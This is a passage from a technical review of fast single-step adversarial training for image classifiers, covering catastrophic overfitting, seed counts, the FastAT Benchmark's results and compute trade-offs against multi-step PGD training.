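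Reporting only the best checkpoint can also hide a collapse. Pan found that plain FGSM training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of his runs under the protocol of Pan and Yao's benchmark. In the benchmark itself, the method still scores 37.28% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points, because averaged weights and checkpoint selection recover some of the earlier robustness. This makes it look mediocre but dependable. Teymourian and colleagues report 0.00% for plain FGSM on the same dataset.

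The best checkpoint shows how robust a network the run produced, and the last one shows whether training stayed stable. If the last checkpoint is a few points less robust than the best, the likely cause is ordinary robust overfitting. If its accuracy under AutoAttack is near zero, training collapsed, even if the best checkpoint is usable. The tester should choose the best checkpoint on validation images, preferably with an attack stronger than PGD-10, and then measure its robustness on the test set.

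### How many runs are enough

Suppose that each run collapses with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest collapse rate that is still compatible with n successes at the usual 95% level:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a collapse | Highest compatible collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
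| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 53% bound applies to Pan's reset rule. Most papers on fast adversarial training use three to five seeds, so "no collapse" in them rules out only failure rates of about half or more. If ELLE's true failure rate under the benchmark's settings were one in three, there would still be a 30% chance that all three seeds finished without collapse and its row showed nothing unusual.

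Showing that a remedy rarely fails takes many runs. At the training times in the benchmark, 29 FGSM runs take about as long as eight PGD runs. That may be reasonable for someone proposing a new method, but not for someone who needs only one network. The latter can accept a higher failure rate, as long as the first four steps of the test reliably detect a failure.

Pan counts a collapse when validation PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. This rule misses his own network with 59.2% validation accuracy, and would also miss the inferred ELLE failure if ELLE's validation and test scores were close.

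The rule also doesn't work on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, no method in the benchmark exceeds 27% under PGD-10, so a drop of 30 points is practically impossible. A relative threshold, such as losing half of the best accuracy so far, would work on all three datasets. The last checkpoint would still need an AutoAttack score to catch failures that PGD-10 misses.

### Larger budgets, longer runs and other networks

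A method that avoids catastrophic overfitting at 8/255 may still be close to it, and training at larger budgets shows how close. In experiments by Teymourian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, MultiGrad had 36.65% PGD-10 accuracy when trained at 12/255 but 0.00% at 16/255. ATAS, which shortens the step for images with large gradients, dropped from 41.91% at 8/255 to 12.08% at 12/255, with a standard deviation of almost ten points. At 16/255, N-FGSM still had 29.23%, and SORA, which adapts the step length to the curvature of the loss, had 27.12%.

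With some settings, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM avoid catastrophic overfitting in a short training run but not in a longer one. A test run should therefore be at least as long as the longest planned run and use the same learning-rate schedule.

Even a small change of architecture can matter. *SORA* compares four networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including two 18-layer residual networks that differ mainly in whether normalisation comes before or after each convolution. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy:

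| Method | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.5% | 14.2% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 44.0% | 43.9% | 45.3% |

The averages for FGSM-RS again combine successes and failures. The ResNet-18 score has a standard deviation of 20.01 points, which fits two runs at zero and one at about 42%. The SENet-18 score fits one run at zero and two at about 41%. (These figures match if *SORA* divides by the number of runs when computing the standard deviation. The same formula would give the failed ELLE run in the benchmark a negative accuracy, so the two papers must use different conventions.)

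Testing on only one architecture would have made FGSM-RS look like either a success or a failure, depending on which was chosen. GradAlign's results also vary by architecture on CIFAR-100, where it scores about 21% on the three smaller networks but 7.74% on the WideResNet.

Some failures in large networks have a cause other than catastrophic overfitting. With the WideResNet, ELLE's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 2.17%, whereas a collapsed network normally still classifies many clean images correctly. Teymourian and colleagues attribute ELLE's problems in WideResNets to numerical overflow, because the penalty can become very large. Fixing this means changing the arithmetic or the penalty's weight, not using a different attack.

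### Other data with the same settings

Most remedies were developed on CIFAR-10, so their default settings may suit that dataset in particular. *SORA* tests this by keeping almost all settings fixed across datasets. On PathMNIST, the set of tissue images, a PreActResNet-18 trained at 8/255 gave these results:

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 55.39% | 18.84% | 1.90% |
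| AAER | 81.43% | 63.18% | 23.75% | 1.89% |
| MultiGrad | 82.11% | 56.90% | 37.29% | 24.94% |
| ELLE | 79.80% | 50.16% | 40.52% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 55.59% | 43.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 83.49% | 55.27% | 47.50% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 77.62% | 57.63% | 54.47% | 50.70% |

N-FGSM is among the most dependable methods on CIFAR-10 but fails here. The failure looks partial under PGD-10, but AutoAttack shows that almost no robustness is left. A network that gave every image the most common label would score 18.64% under any attack, so a tester should calculate this baseline whenever the classes differ in size.

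Teymourian and colleagues also designed SORA and chose two of its settings on PathMNIST, so the table tests how well the other methods transfer to new data, but does not test SORA in the same way. ELLE's result is within a point of SORA's, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation, and PGD-2 is five points better than both.

AAER's 1.89% needs checking before anyone relies on it. AAER adds a penalty to N-FGSM, and its AutoAttack scores match N-FGSM's to within 0.02 points in several rows where the other accuracies differ by much more. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper lists AAER's accuracy as 33.03% on clean images and 43.96% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack can't be higher than clean accuracy for the same networks, because an image misclassified without an attack also counts as an error under one. N-FGSM also scores 43.96% under AutoAttack in that experiment,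 so the AutoAttack column for AAER may contain results from N-FGSM networks.

Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings on PathMNIST. The next table gives PGD-10 accuracy:

| Method | Settings tried | Default | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | Penalty weight from 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.78% | 8.65% |
| ZeroGrad | Share of gradient zeroed, from 0.35 to 0.9 | 5.69% | 16.42% |
| AAER | Ten combinations of three weights | 18.84% | 32.58% |
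| N-FGSM | Seven combinations of noise and step | 18.84% | 37.08% |
| ELLE | Penalty weight from 1,000 to 20,000 | 40.52% | 44.21% |

The default AAER entry is identical to N-FGSM's, including the clean accuracy, but differs from the 23.75% given for AAER in the main results. This is another sign that the two methods' results got mixed up.

The hyperparameter searches don't support the claim that tuning cannot fix these methods. The search for GradAlign stopped at a weight of 1.0, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed 2.5 on SVHN at the same budget. ZeroGrad was still improving at the highest value tried. ELLE's best result is slightly above SORA's 43.56% in the main comparison, and the "default" of 1,000 for ELLE is below the range that Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend.

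On this dataset, N-FGSM improved most when the step was halved to 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%, so no setting in the search worked well on both datasets. This is a problem for someone who wants one setting for every dataset, but less so for someone with a single dataset and time for a few trial runs. The tuned networks still need to be tested with AutoAttack, which the searches did not include, because N-FGSM's PGD-10 score on this dataset was already unreliable at the default settings.

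ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, gives a fairer comparison because nobody tuned SORA on it. At 8/255, SORA reached 18.56% under AutoAttack, against 15.52% for N-FGSM, and its clean accuracy was almost eight points higher. The lead is much smaller than on PathMNIST, and the paper doesn't report how much it varies between seeds. With a WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet, N-FGSM was more robust, at 16.58% against SORA's 14.31%. This contradicts the claim in *SORA* that its method matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting.

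## Robustness and cost compared with multi-step training

Fast training is worthwhile only if the time saved justifies the lost robustness. Comparing results across papers rarely settles this, because the papers use different networks, schedules and hardware. The widest controlled comparison is the FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao released in April 2026. On CIFAR-10, its best fast methods come within half a point of multi-step training and take about 40% as long. However, several choices in the benchmark's protocol affect that ranking.

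### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao reimplemented 19 fast training methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase. With each method, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs and used the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size (128) and random crops and flips. They allowed no extra training images. On public leaderboards such as RobustBench, a high score may come from a larger network or from hundreds of millions of generated images instead of a better training method.

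The perturbation budget is 8/255, and each result is an average over three seeds. The benchmark measures accuracy, training time and peak GPU memory. The paper doesn't specify the GPU or the number of PGD steps used in training, so the ratios between training times are more useful than the times themselves.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, training time in seconds and peak memory in gigabytes. It includes FGSM-UAP, a method not described earlier, which starts the attack from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads the network on many images.

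| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | Memory | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 1.39 | 16.62% | 14.87% | 8,109 | 4.56 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 1,902 | 1.39 | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 | 4.56 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 1.39 | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 1,924 | 1.39 | 25.00% | 18.15% | 8,219 | 4.56 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 | 2.01 | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 | 6.76 |
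| ELLE | 32.46% | 2,943 | 2.50 | 21.21% | 18.81% | 19,270 | 8.85 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 1.90 | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 | 6.58 |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44% | 2,552 | 1.40 | 25.84% | 18.90% | 10,994 | 4.58 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 2.54 | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 1.40 | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 6,954 | 1.30 | 21.44% | 17.04% | 28,575 | 4.47 |
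| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 | 1.39 | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 |

### What the extra time buys

Averaged PGD takes about 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy is 2.7 points higher. The gain is 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny ImageNet. LIET, which removes label information from the perturbations, closes most of that gap. It takes 33% to 40% of averaged PGD's time, and its robust accuracy is half a point lower on CIFAR-10, a quarter of a point lower on CIFAR-100 and about the same on Tiny ImageNet.

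GradAlign is hard to justify at this budget. On CIFAR-10 it takes 2.9 times as long as N-FGSM and scores 0.22 points higher, well within its standard deviation of 0.62 between seeds. On Tiny ImageNet it is less robust than N-FGSM and takes 26% longer than PGD training, the method it was meant to replace.

LIET has lower clean accuracy than averaged PGD, which the AutoAttack column doesn't show. On CIFAR-100, LIET classifies 50.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57.6% for averaged PGD. The gap is 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-PGI, which reuses each image's earlier perturbation, reaches 56.6% and is only a third of a point less robust than LIET. FGSM-UAP has slightly higher clean accuracy than averaged PGD on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet but is about a point less robust.

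Pan and Yao write that the methods rank in broadly the same order across datasets, but NuAT is a clear exception. It has the best score of any fast method on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100, so relying on CIFAR-10 scores alone could lead to a very poor choice of method.

Small differences in training time are weak evidence that one method is faster than another. LIET took 10% less time on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of images at the same size. N-AAER took 16% less time than N-FGSM on CIFAR-100, even though it adds a penalty to N-FGSM and so does more work.

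This variation affects the benchmark's Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both time and robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, plain FGSM and FGSM-RS are on the frontier because they finished 54 and 34 seconds before N-FGSM in runs of more than two hours. N-FGSM is at least 2.4 points more robust than either. On CIFAR-10, the fastest method on the frontier is FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of FGSM-RS designed to converge more smoothly. It scores 48.64% in 1,824 seconds, apparently faster than plain FGSM. But it takes 23% longer than plain FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, where the images are larger, so its lead on CIFAR-10 is probably timing noise.

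### Which PGD result to compare with

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Whether they do depends largely on whether the PGD baseline uses weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than PGD without weight averaging, but none scores higher than PGD with it. None beats averaged PGD on CIFAR-100 either. On Tiny ImageNet, only LIET beats averaged PGD, by 0.11 points, less than averaged PGD's standard deviation of 0.16.

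The PGD row with weight averaging is the fair comparison, because the fast methods also use weight averaging under this protocol. Averaging adds about 1% to PGD's training time on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1 GB of memory, and it raises robust accuracy by 6.2 points.

The row without averaging, at 44.33% under AutoAttack, is also low compared with other papers' results. With the same type of network on CIFAR-10, PGD-10 training reached 46.46% in *SORA*, and Jia and colleagues reported 48.68%. The benchmark's clean accuracy is unusually high (85.35%), as would be expected if the training attack was too weak or the model had robustly overfitted. It is hard to tell which without knowing the number of PGD steps.

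The benchmark also omits the multi-step method TRADES, which was 0.6 points more robust than PGD-10 on a WideResNet-28-10 in *SORA* and 1.6 points more robust on a WideResNet-34-10 in the experiments of Sriramanan and colleagues. It omits two-step PGD too, the obvious alternative for anyone with slightly more compute than FGSM needs.

### A protocol that softens collapses

Averaging the weights or selecting an early checkpoint helps a run that collapses, as plain FGSM does, far more than one that stays stable. This undercuts Pan and Yao's argument that weight averaging, label smoothing and checkpoint selection favour no method because all methods use them.

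The experiments in *SORA* give a rough idea of the effect. They follow the shorter training recipe of Wong and colleagues, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy:

| Method | FastAT Benchmark | *SORA* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 0.0% | 37.3 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 18.6% | 31.5 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.1% | 14.2% | 28.9 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 42.5% | 5.5 |
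| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 44.0% | 3.8 |
| PGD (averaged in the benchmark) | 50.5% | 46.5% | 4.0 |

The stable methods gain four to six points under the benchmark's protocol, and the unstable ones gain about 30 or more. The two sets of experiments also differ in length and method settings, so averaging and checkpoint selection may not explain the whole difference. The contrast is most striking for NuAT, which leads the fast methods in one column and is close to failure in the other.

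The benchmark therefore measures the best network a run can produce under a protective protocol, which is the right measure for someone who will use the same protocol. Someone who uses an ordinary training script and keeps only the final weights should expect results closer to the second column.

Chao Pan, the benchmark's first author, also helped design LIET and FGSM-UAP, which are among its strongest entries, and later wrote the paper on resetting the weights. The results do not look rigged, since NuAT, from another group, has the best CIFAR-10 score of the fast methods, and the code and results are public. Still, a group's methods tend to suit the training settings the group is used to, so a rerun by other researchers would be more convincing.

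### The reset method against averaged PGD

In Pan's later paper, the coupled loss with weight resets becomes the first fast method to beat averaged PGD clearly on one of the three datasets. It uses the benchmark's protocol and takes the benchmark's published scores as baselines. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with the standard deviation between seeds:

| Dataset | Coupled loss with resets | Averaged PGD |
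|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.47 ± 0.11% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods. Pan does not name the dataset for these times, but they match the benchmark's CIFAR results. The method therefore saves a little under half of PGD's training time, even though Pan describes PGD in his results table as several times more computationally intensive than the fast methods. On CIFAR-10, the method's clean accuracy is about 2.7 points lower than that of averaged PGD.

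The CIFAR-100 lead of 0.25 points is doubtful. Pan tried many combinations of loss weights, and his sweeps list AutoAttack accuracy, which his protocol measures on test images. If he chose the weights from those sweeps, he tuned his method on the test set, while averaged PGD had no comparable search.

The small spread between seeds is also odd. Three of the four CIFAR-100 runs scored exactly 27.13%. Scores at a neighbouring setting had a standard deviation of 0.14 points, and with that much variation, three of four scores would be identical about once in 500 cases. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, and readers should be able to tell which from the released logs.

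These doubts don't easily account for the size of the lead on Tiny ImageNet. But the two methods use different losses as well as different attacks, so the result doesn't show that one attack step is better than several. PGD with the same output penalties might do even better, but Pan does not test it.

### Pass counts and measured times

In *SORA*, Teymourian and colleagues count the forward and backward passes of every method they compare. The next table divides their totals by FGSM's and sets them beside the benchmark's measured times, also relative to FGSM:

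| Method | Passes | Time on CIFAR-10 | Time on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NuAT | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| ELLE | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| GradAlign | 1.25 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| PGD (count for ten steps) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The count makes GradAlign appear to need less computation than two-step PGD, which has a value of 1.5. It omits double backpropagation and treats a pass over a tripled batch as one pass. Teymourian and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore batch size and the computation graph, and they measure time and memory separately.

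CIFAR timings can greatly understate how much a method that uses extra images will slow training on larger ones. If its extra images are counted separately, ELLE needs 2.5 times as much computation as FGSM. On CIFAR-10 it takes only 1.5 times as long, presumably because the GPU has spare capacity. On Tiny ImageNet, where each image has four times as many pixels, it takes 2.4 times as long.

For PGD, the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. The ratio measured in the benchmark is well below the pass count, although the times Golgooni and colleagues report match the count.

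Part of the explanation may be that an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, so efficient code can skip the gradients for the weights. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time and a backward pass takes 2, half of it for the weight gradients, then an attack step takes 2 units and a weight update takes 3. FGSM then takes 5 units and PGD-10 takes 23, a ratio of 4.6. The benchmark may also have used fewer than ten steps, since seven would give a ratio of 3.4, close to the measured value.

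### Memory

PGD needs no more memory than FGSM because it takes its steps one at a time and discards the intermediate results of each. Several fast methods need much more. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI's peak memory use is four times that of FGSM because it stores perturbations in arrays of about 4.8 GB each. Keeping these arrays in the computer's main memory would free GPU memory, but would require copying part of them to and from the GPU for every batch.

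Teymourian and colleagues met the same limit with ATAS, which also stores data for the whole training set, and could not run it on Tiny ImageNet with an RTX 4090. In their measurements, ELLE took about twice as long as SORA and needed three times the memory. LIET and FGSM-UAP avoid this memory problem, with peak use within 0.05 GB of FGSM's on both datasets.

### A worked budget

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method that needs several runs to find workable settings is no longer fast, because the trainer could have used PGD instead. On CIFAR-10, one run of averaged PGD takes as long as 3.6 runs of N-FGSM, 2.7 of LIET, 1.9 of the coupled loss with resets or 1.25 of GradAlign. At these rates, the seven-setting search for N-FGSM on PathMNIST would take about as long as two PGD runs.

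Testing adds compute time that does not depend on how the network was trained. For a network with 48% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images, Square Attack uses 5,000 queries per surviving image, or 24 million forward passes in total. A 100-epoch FGSM run needs about 10 million forward-backward pairs, which take roughly as much compute as 30 million forward passes. A full AutoAttack test therefore takes at least half an hour on hardware where FGSM training takes 33 minutes.

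The following budget, in hours, uses the CIFAR-10 times above and half an hour per test:

| Plan | N-FGSM | LIET | Coupled loss with resets | GradAlign | Averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, one test | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Three tuning runs, then one run and one test | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 (no tuning) |
| Three seeds, each tested | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

If the default settings work, N-FGSM saves an hour and a half compared with PGD. Three tuning runs use up that saving, and the other fast methods then take longer in total than PGD. The second row's figures depend on PGD working with its usual settings. That is mostly true for avoiding collapse, but the learning rate and schedule are more likely to need tuning.

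Shorter tuning runs would take less compute, but they may end too early to show a collapse that occurs late in training. Tuning is easier to justify when someone will retrain the network many times on similar data, because the same settings can be reused in every later run.

Failed runs also add to training time. If a method collapses with probability p and the trainer repeats it until a run finishes without collapsing, the expected number of runs is 1/(1 − p). The coupled loss without resets collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs, so it would need two runs on average, or 2.1 hours, slightly more than one run of PGD.

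### Larger networks

The benchmark tests no network deeper than 18 layers, but *SORA* reports results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.26% when trained with N-FGSM, 47.17% with PGD-10 and 47.77% with TRADES. N-FGSM was 1.9 points behind PGD-10, compared with 2.5 points on the ResNet-18, so the gap was no larger on the wider network. Two-step PGD scored 42.69%, lower than N-FGSM.

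These runs were short, however, and PGD-10 gained only 0.7 points from the much larger network. In the longer runs of Sriramanan and colleagues, PGD training gained 3.4 points and NuAT gained 1.6 from replacing a ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-34-10. Multi-step training may therefore benefit more from a larger network when training is long enough.

Larger networks can also require more tuning. With the fixed settings used in *SORA*, ZeroGrad scored 0.00% on the WideResNet, NuAT 7.13% and ELLE 16.89%. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge and colleagues had to raise GradAlign's weight to prevent collapse in a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. On SVHN at 6/255 and above, they found no competitive setting, and some or all runs at each setting gave nearly the same prediction for every image. They say that finding a good configuration may take more tuning, and they don't rule out that GradAlign can work there.

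### Larger perturbation budgets

Single-step training falls further behind multi-step training as the perturbation budget grows. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the space of possible perturbations grows quickly, and ten steps can explore it more thoroughly than one. The FastAT Benchmark cannot show this trend because it uses only one budget, 8/255.

Output penalties help at moderate budgets. *Make Some Noise* reports that at 10/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM with GAT's penalty reached 44.97% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 41.56% for N-FGSM alone and about 45% for PGD-10 training. At 16/255, the same combination trailed PGD-10 training by more than four points. The apparent tie at 10/255 should be checked with AutoAttack, because PGD attacks overestimated GAT's robustness in its designers' experiments.

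A related question is how a network trained at 8/255 copes with a stronger attacker than it was trained for. Teymourian and colleagues tested this with PGD attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Tested at 9/255 | Tested at 13/255 | Tested at 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 44.3% | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| SORA | 44.0% | 28.5% | 14.2% |
| PGD-10 | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |
| TRADES | 45.9% | 32.6% | 20.1% |

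PGD-10 keeps a lead of two to three points throughout. TRADES matches PGD-10 at 9/255 but is almost six points ahead of N-FGSM at 17/255. Comparing the methods only at the training budget would not show this advantage of multi-step training.

### ImageNet and transformers

Most comparisons on the full ImageNet dataset are between fast methods. De Jorge and colleagues tested only methods that need about as much compute as FGSM, because of the computation involved, so their table doesn't include PGD. At 2/255, plain FGSM did as well as any other method they tested, with 38.21% robust accuracy against 38.07% for N-FGSM. N-FGSM helped only at 6/255, where plain FGSM collapsed.

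In the closest comparison with multi-step training, Sriramanan and colleagues found NuAT one point less robust than PGD on a 100-class subset. Fast training on large photographs therefore looks feasible, but the evidence does not show how much robustness it loses on the full dataset.

There is even less evidence on vision transformers. These networks split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, so explanations of collapse based on convolutional filters may not apply to them. Neither Pan and Yao nor de Jorge and colleagues include a transformer. *SORA* adds experiments with one small transformer, ViT-Small, and cites two earlier studies of fast adversarial training for transformers. Both studies relied on pre-training, which takes additional compute, and they don't show how single-step training compares with PGD when a transformer starts from random weights.
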